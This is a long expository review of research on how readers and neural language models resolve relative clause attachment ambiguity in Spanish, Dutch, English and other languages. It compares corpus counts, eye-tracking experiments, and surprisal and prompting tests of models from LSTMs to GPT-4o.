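Recency explains the result, but it could also be that the networks had learned that English relative clauses usually attach low and applied that pattern where it doesn't hold. Davis and van Schijndel also suggested why a recency bias might persist in real text even though it was so easily overcome in the artificial language. Other phrases, such as "with the telescope" in "saw the man with the telescope", have to attach to something too, and each kind may favour high or low attachment to a different degree. When the evidence conflicts,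 a network may default to the nearest noun.

### Spanish: no high preference

Spanish can separate the two accounts. If the English networks had overlearned a habit of English, networks trained on Spanish should learn the Spanish habit and attach the relative clause high. The test works the same way. The singular verb "estaba" points to the nephew in "el sobrino de los maestros que estaba divorciado" (the nephew of the teachers who was divorced) and to the teacher in "los sobrinos del maestro que estaba divorciado" (the nephews of the teacher who was divorced).

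On Fernández's sentences, the Spanish networks showed no preference, with a Bayes factor below 1/3. On the larger set, they slightly preferred low attachment. The mean difference was 0.211, which makes the verb about 1.16 times as probable when it agrees with the nearer noun. The readers in Fernández's experiment preferred high attachment.

The 2020 study took the readers' preference for high attachment as established, but researchers have since disputed how firm it is. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Spanish speakers' choices vary with experimental conditions.

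### What Spanish text contains

After finding this apparent failure to learn, Davis and van Schijndel counted the relative clauses in the training text whose attachment was clear. In Spanish Wikipedia, low attachment was 69% more frequent than high, so high attachments made up 100/269, or about 37%, of these clauses. In a corpus of Spanish newswire, low attachment was 21% more frequent, so the share of high attachments was 100/221, or about 45%.

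Networks trained on the artificial language learned to prefer low attachment from any mixture with 40% or less high attachment, and Spanish Wikipedia falls in that range. Spanish newswire falls between the tested mixtures of 40% and 50%, so the experiment doesn't show which preference networks would learn from it. In both corpora, Spanish writers attach low more often than high, even though Spanish readers are thought to prefer high attachment in ambiguous sentences.

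It is hard to call this a failure of the networks, because by a rough calculation a perfect predictor of Spanish Wikipedia would have resembled Spanish readers even less. If the proportions in the clear cases also held for sentences like the test items, such a predictor would assign "estaba" 1.69 times as much probability when it agreed with the nearer noun. The difference in surprisal would be log₂ 1.69, or about 0.76 bits. The networks' actual difference was 0.211 bits on one set of sentences and indistinguishable from zero on the other, so they leaned the same way as their text, but less strongly.

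The calculation has two weaknesses. Clauses with clear attachment may differ from ambiguous ones, and encyclopedia articles rarely cover the kind of subject matter in the test sentences, such as a divorced nephew. Davis and van Schijndel add that people seem to learn attachment as a general feature of their language, so how they attach prepositional phrases influences how they attach relative clauses. A network might do the same and end up with a preference that no single construction in the corpus shows. The corpus count therefore makes the Spanish result unsurprising but doesn't prove that it was inevitable.

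More Spanish Wikipedia text would leave the share of high attachments at about 37%, while switching from an encyclopedia to newspapers changes it by eight points. The kind of text matters more here than the amount, though neither kind produces an even split between high and low attachment.

The English control is different because "the boys that the girl hated that was boring" is ungrammatical however often relative clauses attach low in English text. Stacked relative clauses like these are rare, though, and more text might give a network enough examples to learn them better. The study didn't test this.

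### From production to comprehension

Davis and van Schijndel attribute the Spanish mismatch to a difference between writing and reading. In their account, writers' choices of structure are influenced by syntax and by information structure, which is how a sentence presents what is already under discussion and what is new. Readers are sensitive to both of these and also to pragmatic and discourse factors, such as whether one clause explains another. The biases of production are therefore a proper subset of the biases of comprehension, and a network that learns only from text has access only to the production biases.

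They suspect that agreement avoids this problem because it has "robust manifestations in a production signal". The verb's form explicitly ties it to one noun, while attachment is inherently ambiguous. They argue that tests containing only sentences with one correct reading therefore overestimate what a model has understood.

The strongest form of their hypothesis is that "no amount of production data" will ever make such models behave like people in comprehension. They offer this as the extreme version of a suspicion, but elsewhere in the discussion they say without hedging that the mismatch invalidates the assumption that web text contains the biases needed for language understanding.

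The experiment supports a narrower claim than one about "no amount of production data." LSTMs trained on Spanish Wikipedia did not learn to prefer high attachment, which is unsurprising given the mixture of attachments in that text. Production data also includes conversation, fiction, and exchanges in which one person misreads a phrase and another corrects them, and the study did not count attachments in these kinds of text.

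The evidence for the subset claim is also less direct than it appears. Davis and van Schijndel rely on work by Kehler and Rohde, including *Pronominal Reference and Pragmatic Enrichment* (2015), which reports an experiment on pronouns. In that experiment, a hint about why something happened changed how people read "he" but not how readily they chose a pronoun when writing. Extending this result to relative clauses is a conjecture. The experiment is even slightly at odds with the strong form of the hypothesis, because Kehler and Rohde used passages that people had completed freely to predict how people would read the pronoun. If readers' biases can be predicted from what people write, then text contains more of them than the word "subset" suggests.

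The contrast with agreement also doesn't explain everything that Davis and van Schijndel use it to explain. They call it the likely reason why adding data doesn't improve models, and cite the 2019 study of 125 LSTMs. But that study tested agreement, which text is supposed to mark well, and more text did help on several constructions.

There is precedent for caution about such conclusions. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) found that a word-predicting LSTM did worse than chance on agreement when attractors came before the verb. They concluded that word prediction was not sufficient for learning agreement and that networks needed a more direct training signal. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got reliable agreement from LSTMs trained only on word prediction. Attachment is different because the corpus counts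 give a reason for the failure that better training would not remove.

If the missing information is about readers, the obvious remedy is to train models on data from readers. Davis and van Schijndel mention some early successes with this, including work by Sigrid Klerke and colleagues, who improved a sentence-shortening program by also training it to predict where readers look. Van Schijndel ended the 2021 talk by asking what kind of training signal comprehension needs.

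### What a larger network would change

The 2020 study used one type of network and one genre of text, and it did not vary the amount of text. However, its corpus counts and its results from the artificial language together suggest that more of the same text would not help.

Davis and van Schijndel filled part of this gap within the year. Their paper *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020) compared 25 new LSTMs with two transformers. TransformerXL had learned from the same Wikipedia articles as the LSTMs, and GPT-2 XL from far more text of many kinds. The test phrases were in English and contrasted, for example, "the chef of the aristocrats who was" with "the chef of the aristocrats who were". The LSTMs never favoured the first noun. TransformerXL favoured it in about a quarter of the items, and GPT-2 XL in 9% or 23%, depending on the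 type of main verb.

A strong preference for low attachment is therefore not unique to LSTMs, and a much larger and more varied corpus did not remove it. English readers also tend to attach low, so the preference alone does not count against the models. But people are more likely to attach high after certain verbs, such as "scolded" in "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who", and none of the models reliably showed this shift.

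Transformers process each word through a series of layers, and the study also measured how closely the numbers that represent "was" or "were" in those layers resembled those for each noun. In the earlier layers, the verb more closely resembled the noun it agreed with, the grammatically correct link. By the final layers, which determine the prediction, that distinction had disappeared. Davis and van Schijndel took this as a sign that a preference for nearby words overrides what the models have learned about syntax. It also suggests that these models learned more about attachment from text than their predictions show, which fits poorly with the idea that the information is missing from the text altogether.

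Scale has not obviously closed the gap in Spanish either. *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) reports that much larger models still default to low attachment in Spanish.

The test's indirectness also remains a problem, because a model's guess about the next word is a guess about what a writer would do. If writers and readers differ as much as Davis and van Schijndel believe, we should expect some mismatch with readers even from a model that predicts writing perfectly. Models that can answer questions can be tested more directly.

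### Principle B and the limits of data

The attachment study became one of three cases in Davis's doctoral dissertation, *On the Limitations of Data* (2022), which argues that text cannot teach a model some fundamental parts of human language and that the gaps show what the human mind must contribute. The other two cases are implicit causality, the way verbs such as "detest" suggest who caused the feeling or event, and Principle B, the rule that a plain pronoun like "him" can't refer to the subject of its own clause. In "Bill told Clark that Robert had deceived him", "him" can refer to Bill or Clark but not Robert.

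People apply Principle B very early. They slow down at a pronoun whose gender doesn't match the people it could refer to, but most experiments find that the gender of a person the rule excludes doesn't affect their reading. Davis (2022), in *Incremental Processing of Principle B*, tested whether GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-3, which range from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters, do the same. Davis subtracted the surprisal of "him" after a noun of the same gender from its surprisal after a noun of the other gender.

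Where the rule allows "him" to refer to the noun, all four models behaved like people, with higher surprisal when the genders didn't match. Where the rule excludes the noun, its gender should have made no difference, but "him" was more surprising when the noun referred to a man than when it referred to a woman. The models had learned to treat the excluded position differently, though not in the way that readers do.

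Davis's explanation is based on how often different pronouns appear in text. Suppose writers mention Bill adoring men and women equally often, and that when the adored person is a man, he is someone else twice as often as he is Bill. Then 50% of the sentences are "Bill adores her", 33% are "Bill adores him" and 17% are "Bill adores himself". By the same reasoning, "him" has a probability of 50% after "Sue adores". The surprisal of "him" is therefore 1.58 bits after "Bill adores" and 1 bit after "Sue adores", a difference of −0.58 in Davis's measure. Principle B thus makes "him" less likely after "Bill adores", even though all these sentences are grammatical. Davis found a similar pattern in the Pile, the public collection of text on which GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained.

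This shows the Spanish result more clearly, because the models' predictions are reasonable for text but differ from readers' expectations. The effect mostly grew with the number of parameters, so the larger models matched readers less closely on these sentences.

Larger models did better on another kind of sentence. In "While driving him to school on Friday, Thomas", the pronoun comes first, and Principle B prevents it from referring to Thomas. People ignore the gender of "him" when they reach the name. So did GPT-J and GPT-3, while the smaller GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo expected a man's name. GPT-Neo and GPT-J learned from the same collection of text, so its content can't explain the difference between them. Even GPT-J matched only the pattern of people's reading times, not the size of the delay. When the pronoun may refer to the subject, a mismatched name slowed readers by 63 milliseconds, but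 the surprisals of GPT-Neo and GPT-J predicted a delay of about 5 milliseconds.

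## Dutch and Spanish readers compared with what people write

Psycholinguists found a mismatch between Dutch readers and written Dutch in the 1990s, two decades before Davis and van Schijndel tested their Spanish networks. The attempts to explain it show how much such a comparison depends on which phrases researchers count.

### The tuning hypothesis

In 1979 the psycholinguist Lyn Frazier proposed that readers of every language attach new words to the phrase they are currently reading, if the grammar allows it. For "Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", this principle predicts that readers will think the actress was on the balcony. In 1988 Fernando Cuetos and Don Mitchell found that Spanish readers tend to think it was the servant, so the principle could not hold for every language.

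Mitchell, Cuetos and their colleagues proposed the tuning hypothesis to explain why Spanish and English readers differ. Under this hypothesis, readers keep track of how each kind of ambiguity is resolved, and when they meet it again they first try the resolution they have met most often. The two groups would then differ because the language around them differs. Such a reader learns much as a language model does, from the frequencies of what other people have produced.

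The hypothesis implies that the reading people prefer should also be the more common one in a corpus. Early counts in Spanish, French and English matched readers' preferences, according to *Relative Clause Attachment in Dutch* (Desmet, De Baecke and colleagues, 2006). Dutch was the exception. Readers consistently preferred high attachment in experiments, but Mitchell and Marc Brysbaert found 469 relative clauses with low attachment and only 206 (about 31%) with high attachment in a corpus of Dutch newspaper and magazine articles. These figures come from *Disambiguation preferences and corpus frequencies in noun phrase conjunction* (Desmet and Gibson, 2003).

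One clear mismatch like this between readers and text is stronger evidence than several matches, since something else may have shaped both when they agree. A mismatch means that readers can't simply be following the frequencies in text, so a model that does follow them will end up unlike a reader. Davis and van Schijndel later made much the same argument about Spanish.

### Sorting the Dutch clauses by noun

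Anyone who tests the tuning hypothesis has to decide what counts as the same ambiguity. Psycholinguists call this choice the grain size. A very fine grain would include only clauses that follow the exact words "the servant of the actress", so almost every count would be zero. A coarse grain would include every relative clause that follows any two nouns joined by "of". Mitchell and Brysbaert used a coarse grain for their totals.

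In *The correspondence between sentence production and corpus frequencies in modifier attachment*, Brysbaert, Desmet and De Baecke (2002) re-examined the Dutch corpus, sorting the cases by whether each noun referred to a person. High attachment was more common when the first noun did, as in "the servant of the actress". The surplus of low attachments came entirely from phrases such as "the car of the salesman". The Dutch reading experiments had mostly used phrases whose first noun referred to a person, so psycholinguists had been comparing readers' choices on those phrases with a corpus dominated by the other kind.

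Brysbaert and colleagues also gave people the start of a sentence, such as "Someone shot the servant of the actress who", and asked them to write the first ending that came to mind. They mostly described the first noun when it was a person and the second noun when the first was a thing.

Edited articles might be a poor sample of the Dutch that people read, so Desmet and colleagues repeated the count on a wider range of text in their 2006 study. They used nearly 1,700 newspaper and magazine articles, about 13 million words from online newsgroups and about 15 million from chat channels, with samples from both Belgium and the Netherlands. They extracted every sentence containing "die" (who or that), picked out the clauses that followed two nouns joined by "van" (of), and kept the 1,065 cases in which meaning or grammar made the attachment clear. Low attachment was more common in all six samples,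 and high attachment accounted for 18% to 38% of cases.

Three judges classified the nouns as animate or inanimate. During the classification, the researchers noticed that some animate nouns, such as "government" and "trade union", behaved differently from nouns for individual people, so they also separated concrete nouns from abstract ones.

| First noun | Example | High attachments | Low attachments | Share high |
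|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate, concrete | "the servant of the actress" | 111 | 36 | 76% |
| Animate, abstract | "the football club of the trainer" | 25 | 30 | 45% |
| Inanimate, concrete | "the car of the salesman" | 59 | 124 | 32% |
| Inanimate, abstract | "the decisions of the president" | 97 | 583 | 14% |
| All cases | | 292 | 773 | 27% |

The overall share of high attachment, 27%, is an average weighted by how often each kind of noun occurs. Abstract things such as decisions make up 64% of the cases and nearly always attach low, which pulls the average down. Individual people and animals attach high 76% of the time but make up only 14% of the cases, so they have little effect on it. A reader or model that relied on the overall share would misread phrases like "the servant of the actress", although the text contains the evidence to get them right.

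There is little evidence about the kind of phrase psycholinguists usually test. Most of their test sentences name two people, but only 29 of the 1,065 cases have two concrete animate nouns. Of these, 19 attached high and 10 low. If writers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven. The evidence for high attachment therefore comes mostly from the larger group in the table's top row, which also includes phrases whose second noun is an organisation or a thing.

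### Eye movements and the finer counts

The corpus and the writing task both concern what people write, so Desmet and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 48 students at Ghent University to test whether readers follow the finer pattern too. The second noun in each test sentence was a person, and the first was one of the four kinds in the table. One set of sentences, translated from Dutch, described a population that respects the advisors, organizations, documents or decisions "of the president that guarantee there will be no war". In Dutch as in English, the plural verb "guarantee" fits the advisors and the singular "guarantees" fits the president.

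The measure was the time from when a reader's eyes first reached this verb until they moved past it, including any time spent looking back. A longer time suggests that the verb had contradicted the reader's first choice. The second noun was always a person, so the corpus shares below come only from clauses whose second noun was also a person.

| First noun | Share of high attachment in the corpus | Time when the verb fits the first noun | Time when the verb fits "president" |
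|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors | 66% | 515 ms | 656 ms |
| Organizations | 22% | 459 ms | 434 ms |
| Documents | 19% | 487 ms | 464 ms |
| Decisions | 8% | 489 ms | 447 ms |

Readers were faster with high attachment for the advisors and with low attachment for the other three, which matches the direction of the corpus counts in every row. The kind of noun had a statistically significant effect on attachment preference. Of the individual differences, however, only the 141 milliseconds for the advisors was significant. The others, between 23 and 42 milliseconds, could be noise.

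The strongest preference in the corpus, for low attachment after nouns like "decisions", produced only a weak effect in readers. Desmet and colleagues suggest that their sentences may have biased readers toward the first noun, because the two nouns were always the object of the main verb and the relative clause always followed immediately. In the corpus, the nouns occurred in many positions and other words often came before the clause. To check that meaning did not favor the advisors, they also had another 25 people rate the ideas as separate sentences. These raters found "The advisors of the president guarantee there will be no war" and its counterparts slightly less plausible than the versions about the president.

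A fair objection to this whole approach is that researchers who choose the grain size after the coarse count has failed can probably find some way of dividing the cases that fits the hypothesis. The split by animacy did begin as such a repair. But it then led to a new prediction, that the familiar Dutch preference for high attachment would disappear after three of the four kinds of noun. The eye-tracking results matched that prediction, though they did not firmly establish a preference for low attachment instead.

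Desmet and colleagues' results contradict the original tuning hypothesis, which was based only on counts of structures. The researchers point out that their results also contradict a neural network by Patrick Sturt and colleagues that learned attachment from a sentence's structure and the grammatical categories of its words. Such a network can't treat "advisors" and "decisions" differently, because both are nouns. Modern language models take the words themselves as input, so in principle they can learn the finer pattern.

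Readers may not have learned their preference from how often each attachment appears in text. In most relative clauses the word "who" or "that" is the subject, and people tend to put living, concrete things in subject position. This habit could lead writers to attach clauses to people and lead readers to expect it. Where readers got their preference hardly matters for a language model, because if one cause shapes both writing and reading, text will contain a trace of that preference.

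### Joining phrases with "and"

The same stages occurred in a dispute about English phrases with "and" after a chain of three nouns. "The host told a joke about a man with an umbrella and one" can continue "with a dog", which adds a second man, or "about a woman with a dog", which adds a second joke. The first is a middle attachment, because "one" joins the middle noun, "man", and the second is a high attachment, because "one" joins the first noun, "joke".

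Counts from two corpora of a million words each favoured the middle noun over the high one, by 195 to 122 in the figures Desmet and Gibson report. *The relationship between the frequency and the processing complexity of linguistic structure* (1996) compared such counts with people's ratings of difficulty and found no correlation. *Disambiguation Preferences in Noun Phrase Conjunction Do Not Mirror Corpus Frequency* (Gibson and Schütze, 1999) then timed readers who pressed a key to reveal each word. Readers were faster with high attachments than with middle ones. In the first experiment, they correctly answered 88% of the questions about high attachments and 39% of those about middle attachments, which is worse than guessing.

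Gibson and Schütze concluded that reading and writing must work partly by different principles. In both, the limits of memory favour nearby nouns, but they proposed that another factor also draws readers to the first noun. One candidate was a preference for phrases close to the main verb, which people keep active in memory. The factor would help readers settle an ambiguity, while writers don't need it because they already know what they mean. Davis and van Schijndel explain Spanish in a similar way, with biases that affect comprehension but not production.

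Four years later Gibson and Timothy Desmet, one of the researchers behind the finer Dutch counts, tested a simpler explanation. The 1999 sentences had all used the pronoun "one", and people tend to link a pronoun to whatever was mentioned first. Gibson and Schütze had considered this and found that middle attachments were still more common, by 16 to 7, among corpus examples with pronouns. But those examples included words such as "its", and "one" itself occurred only twice, once with each attachment.

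Desmet and Gibson therefore looked at the more common case in which "and" follows only two nouns. Low attachments outnumbered high ones by 2,544 to 1,196 overall, but high attachments led by 30 to 7 when the added phrase contained "one". The reading experiments had again used sentences from a subgroup whose preference was the opposite of the overall one.

They then ran the reading experiment with and without the pronoun "one". After "a column about a soccer team from the suburbs and", some sentences continued with "one" and others with a full phrase such as "a baseball team" or "an article about a baseball team". The 48 English readers were faster with high attachment when the sentence used "one", as in 1999. That advantage disappeared with a full phrase. An eye-tracking experiment with 32 Dutch readers gave the same result.

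This removed the evidence for a factor found only in reading, because "one" favours the first noun in text as well, but it did not show that readers match the corpus. Without "one", most comparisons found no reliable difference between attachment to the first noun and attachment to the middle noun. The few differences gave only modest support to the middle noun. For example, readers looked back more at the end of Dutch sentences with attachment to the first noun. In the corpus, attachment to the middle noun is more common by about three to two. The 2006 paper describes readers as having less trouble with attachment to the middle noun, which is a little stronger than the experiments warrant.

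### How firm is the Spanish preference?

The Dutch work suggests that a preference measured on one kind of phrase may not hold for others. The case against the Spanish networks also depends on readers having a real preference for high attachment, which linguists have challenged on other grounds.

Nino Grillo and João Costa argued in 2014 that Spanish readers only appear to attach relative clauses high, because many of the clauses are not relative clauses. For example, "Vi al hijo del panadero que corría en el parque" can mean "I saw the son of the baker who was running in the park", where either the son or the baker was running. It can also mean "I saw the son of the baker running in the park", where the clause describes an event I saw. Linguists call the clause in this second reading a pseudo-relative. It looks identical to a relative clause, but only the son can be the runner. English has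 no pseudo-relatives of this form, so English readers would not be drawn to the son in this way.

Grillo and Costa argue that readers of every language attach relative clauses low unless the grammar allows a pseudo-relative, which readers prefer because it is simpler. Pseudo-relatives are possible only after verbs of perception such as "see" and "hear". Fernández's sentence about having dinner with the nephew of the teacher has no such verb. If their hypothesis is right, Spanish readers should attach "that was divorced" low, to the teacher, and the networks' slight lean in that direction would not be a failure.

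De Pedis, Zawiszewski and Laka (2025) tested the hypothesis in *The actress was not on the balcony*, with two experiments on native speakers of European Spanish. They first had other speakers rate how natural each noun was as the subject of the verb in the clause, to make sure the nouns' meanings did not favour either attachment.

In the first experiment, the grammatical number of the verb in the relative clause determined which noun the clause attached to. Carmen either saw or called "the grandsons of the shopkeeper" or "the grandson of the shopkeepers", and the plural verb "fumaban" (were smoking) could fit only the plural noun. Of the two main verbs, only "saw" permits a pseudo-relative. The 153 participants included in the analysis read word by word and then answered a question about who was smoking. They were right 86% of the time when the clause attached high and 61% when it attached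 low, with either main verb. They also read the verb in the clause faster after high attachment, but by only about 6 milliseconds. The difference in accuracy is much more convincing, and it means that readers often chose the first noun even when the grammar ruled it out.

The second experiment used ambiguous sentences with both nouns in the singular. The 78 participants chose high attachment more often than low, and it again made no difference whether Carmen saw the grandson or called him. They also answered faster when they chose high attachment, taking about 3.1 seconds compared with 3.3 for low attachment.

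These experiments are strong evidence that pseudo-relatives don't account for the whole Spanish preference, but they don't show that pseudo-relatives never have an influence. De Pedis and colleagues also discuss Grillo and Costa's questionnaire in Italian, which has pseudo-relatives too. People chose high attachment in 56.6% of the sentences that allowed a pseudo-relative and in 32.8% to 44% of those that did not. De Pedis and colleagues object that the hypothesis requires people to choose high attachment nearly always in the first group and low attachment nearly always in the second. That standard is demanding, since few preferences in this field are so clear. A better reason for doubt is that the sentences also differed in where the clause stood and in the noun's role in it, so the gap may have more than one cause.

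Other experiments on Spanish give less clear results. Miriam Aguilar and Grillo found that people chose high attachment only 51% and 55% of the time in two conditions that allowed a pseudo-relative. Adding a third noun can reverse the preference. Gibson and Schütze describe a study with sentences about "the secretary of the professor of the courses that the students disliked", in which Spanish readers found it easiest to attach the clause to the nearest noun, the courses. When the sentences had only the professor and the courses, readers preferred to attach the clause to the professor.

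The length of the clause and the rhythm readers hear in their heads also affect attachment. Barbara Hemforth and colleagues, among others, have studied these effects. De Pedis and colleagues kept every sentence on one line because a line break can create a pause that shifts the attachment. Experimenters who ignore such details may find a different preference in the same language.

The Spanish preference for high attachment is therefore fairly firm for sentences with two people and a single relative clause, the kind that Davis and van Schijndel took from Fernández, but it is not a general fact about Spanish relative clauses. The pairs that De Pedis and colleagues used, such as a grandson and a shopkeeper, were also people, so their results don't cover phrases like "the decisions of the president", for which Dutch readers lost their preference for high attachment.

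### What an overall count can show

The 37% share of high attachments in Spanish Wikipedia is an overall figure, like the 27% in the Dutch corpus. Most of the Dutch clauses after nouns for individual people attached high, despite the low overall share. Spanish may have the same pattern, but the Dutch counts can't establish that. Gibson and Schütze cite a small Spanish count by Cuetos and colleagues in which 60% of the clauses attached high, so the overall share in Spanish evidently varies a good deal between samples.

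An overall count that does not match readers' preferences therefore does not show that the text lacks the information. To show that, someone would have to count clauses after the same kinds of noun as in the test sentences and still find that writers attach them low.

The Spanish networks took individual words as input, so if the finer pattern was in Wikipedia, they failed to learn it, possibly because it was too rare. Desmet and colleagues found only 29 clear cases with two concrete animate nouns in about 28 million words of newsgroups and chat plus nearly 1,700 articles, and Wikipedia probably has few sentences about people's servants and nephews. More text of the same kind would have the same overall share of high attachments but more of these rare cases. A model trained on enough of it might learn to attach clauses high after "nephew" and low after "decisions", which a forecast based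 on the overall share would miss.

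## Relative clause attachment in large language models

The largest language models have learned from many thousands of times as much text as the Spanish networks that Davis and van Schijndel trained in 2020. That text must contain many more of the rare relative clauses about people's nephews and servants, which might have taught the models to attach clauses as readers do. Several groups have tested this since 2025, and their results conflict. In Spanish, some models almost never choose high attachment, while others choose it up to 88% of the time. The groups also measured attachment in different ways, which can give opposite results for the same sentence.

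### One sentence measured in two ways

Some researchers measure surprisal, as Davis and van Schijndel did. Others prompt the model with a question and record its answer.

*Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers* (Kamerath and De Santo, 2025) includes the sentence "Jim saw the son of the doctors that was having dinner". To measure surprisal, a researcher gives the model the sentence through "that" and compares two possible next words. "Was" fits only the son, and "were" fits only the doctors. If the model gives "was" a probability of 0.1 and "were" a probability of 0.2, "were" has the lower surprisal, which counts as a preference for low attachment.

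Prompting needs an ambiguous sentence, so the doctors become one doctor: "Jim saw the son of the doctor that was having dinner." The researcher adds "Who was having dinner? 1. the son 2. the doctor" and records the number the model gives. By now the model has processed the whole clause. Suppose it still leans 2 to 1 toward the doctor when it reaches "was", but "having dinner" is three times as likely in a clause about the son. Combining the two gives

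P(son | whole clause) = (1 × 3) / (1 × 3 + 2 × 1) = 60%

The same model therefore prefers low attachment by one measure and high attachment by the other, and neither measurement is wrong.

Prompting can also exaggerate a preference. If the model always gives its most probable answer, a 60% preference for "the son" produces that answer every time, whereas a group of readers with the same preference would split 60 to 40.

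Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with measuring word probabilities directly, using tasks with a known answer. In one of their examples, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. Across six models, direct probabilities generally gave results as good as or better than prompts, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. A wrong answer to a prompt therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

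In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song (2025) tested 21 open-source models in a similar way. If a model could consult its own knowledge, its answers about grammar should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song found no evidence of this closer match.

These results favour probabilities as a measure of grammar. For attachment, though, prompting is the more direct test, because the question about dinner is close to what psycholinguists ask their participants. But a chat model's answers also depend on instruction training, the later stage in which developers train it to follow requests, so they can't be attributed to the original training text alone.

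### Surprisal in Italian and English

Kamerath and De Santo measured surprisal in five transformers on Italian, whose readers generally prefer high attachment. Two of the models were trained only on Italian and three on many languages. The 24 sets of sentences contrasted sentences such as "Maria heard the grandma of the girls who was screaming the insults" with versions in which the girls were screaming. Half of the sentences used a verb like "worked with" in place of one like "heard", which rules out a pseudo-relative.

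None of the five models showed a reliable preference for either attachment, and the main verb made no reliable difference. The three multilingual models were also tested twice in English, where people prefer low attachment in both tests. BERT preferred low attachment in one test, XLM-RoBERTa preferred high attachment in both, and XLM showed no reliable preference in either.

These results deserve little weight. In all the examples that Kamerath and De Santo print, the first noun is singular and the second plural, so "was" always signals high attachment. A model that finds "was" more likely than "were" would therefore seem to prefer high attachment. Davis and van Schijndel avoided this problem by keeping "was" and changing which noun was singular.

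The surprisals are also implausibly high. Four of the five models learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and their typical surprisal for the Italian verb was between 25 and 46. It was 2.5 for GePpeTto, the only one that predicts text from left to right. In English, the surprisal of "was" or "were" was around 20 or more, a probability of about one in a million or less for a very ordinary word. The measurement probably doesn't suit models that fill in hidden words, so the lack of a preference in Italian may come from the method.

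Left-to-right models do at least respond to the ambiguity. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold", where only the mother can have given birth, and "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", where either could have. All six had higher average surprisal for the ambiguous sentences.

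The models' internal representations of the ambiguous sentences also tended to have a slightly higher intrinsic dimension, meaning that they varied in more independent directions. These models therefore process a sentence differently when two readings compete, but the experiment doesn't show which reading they favour.

### Five chat models in six languages

So Young Lee, Russell Scheinberg, Amber Shore and Ameeta Agrawal used prompting in *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models*. They took 128 sentences per language, such as "The cameraman hated the relative of the actor who drank", from an experiment by Barbara Hemforth and colleagues, and added Japanese and Korean versions. Using a prompt translated into each language, they asked the model to identify the relative clause and then the person it describes. The table gives the percentage of answers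 with high attachment, to the nearest whole number.

| Language | Readers' preference, according to Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 23 |
| Spanish | Low | 22 | 39 | 48 | 81 | 88 |
| French | High | 27 | 44 | 54 | 79 | 81 |
| German | High | 27 | 46 | 65 | 69 | 93 |
| Japanese | High | 70 | 60 | 55 | 33 | 52 |
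| Korean | High | 4 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 |

All five models attach low in English. GPT-4o chose the first noun in only one of the 128 sentences. In the other European languages, attachment varies more between models than between languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro attached high in more than 80% of the Spanish, French and German sentences, while GPT-4o did so in about a quarter.

A chat model can therefore prefer high attachment, so language models do not always attach low. But Gemini's 88% in Spanish counts as a mismatch because Lee and colleagues took Spanish readers to prefer low attachment. In Hemforth's experiment, Spanish readers' preference varied with the length and position of the clause. In a second paper, the same four researchers took Spanish readers to prefer high attachment, which would have made Gemini's result a match. These disagreements about Spanish readers suggest that whether a model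 matches human readers can depend on which human experiment it is compared with.

The Japanese and Korean figures are much less reliable. Lee and colleagues excluded answers in which the model did not correctly identify the relative clause. This removed fewer than 5% of the answers in each European language, but 57.81% in Japanese and 53.75% in Korean. That left about 270 of 640 answers in Japanese and 296 of 640 in Korean. Claude 3 Opus supplied a large share of these because it identified the clauses best, so some of the other models' percentages may be based on very few sentences.

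Some models also answered Japanese and Korean prompts in English, and Llama 3 did so for almost all of the Korean ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models translate such sentences internally. That would explain why the models attach low in Korean, as in English, although Korean readers prefer high attachment. The explanation doesn't fit Japanese, where four of the five models attached high more than half the time. A shortage of Korean text may be part of the cause, since Korean is the only one of the six languages that a widely used classification does not count as rich in training resources.

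Like people, the models chose high attachment slightly more often when the relative clause was long, as in "who too frequently drank". In Spanish, French and German, they also generally did so when the two nouns were the object of the sentence. Matching the direction of such effects is easier than matching the overall preference.

### Answer order and the MultiWho sentences

The second paper by the same four researchers, *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, introduced MultiWho, a dataset of 96 sentence sets in each of six languages, with Russian and Chinese replacing French and German. The paper tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) on sentences such as "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", each followed by a question with two numbered choices.

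Sixty-five English speakers answered the same questions and chose the first noun 26.8% of the time. The models chose it 15% to 20% of the time, so they preferred low attachment more strongly than the English speakers did.

In the other languages, the models also mostly attached low, although earlier experiments had found that readers of Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish prefer high attachment. Llama 3.1 was an exception, attaching high in about 58% of the Russian sentences and 56% of the Spanish ones. Only English speakers took part in the new experiment, so the mismatch in the other four languages depends on human results from different sentences. This is a serious weakness, because the Dutch readers' preferences changed with the kind of noun.

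The researchers also varied the order of the choices and concluded that the models answered fairly consistently, but order had a larger effect in their figures than this conclusion suggests. The table gives the percentage of high attachment in Spanish.

| Model | First noun listed first | First noun listed second | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.6 | 37.5 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
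| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5 | 62.5 | 55.8 |

In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and language, the model chose a noun more often when it was listed second. Sometimes the order changed which attachment the model chose more often. In Korean, for example, Llama 3.1 chose high attachment 22.9% of the time with one order and 55.2% with the other. Such shifts are an effect of the questionnaire and aren't evidence about grammar.

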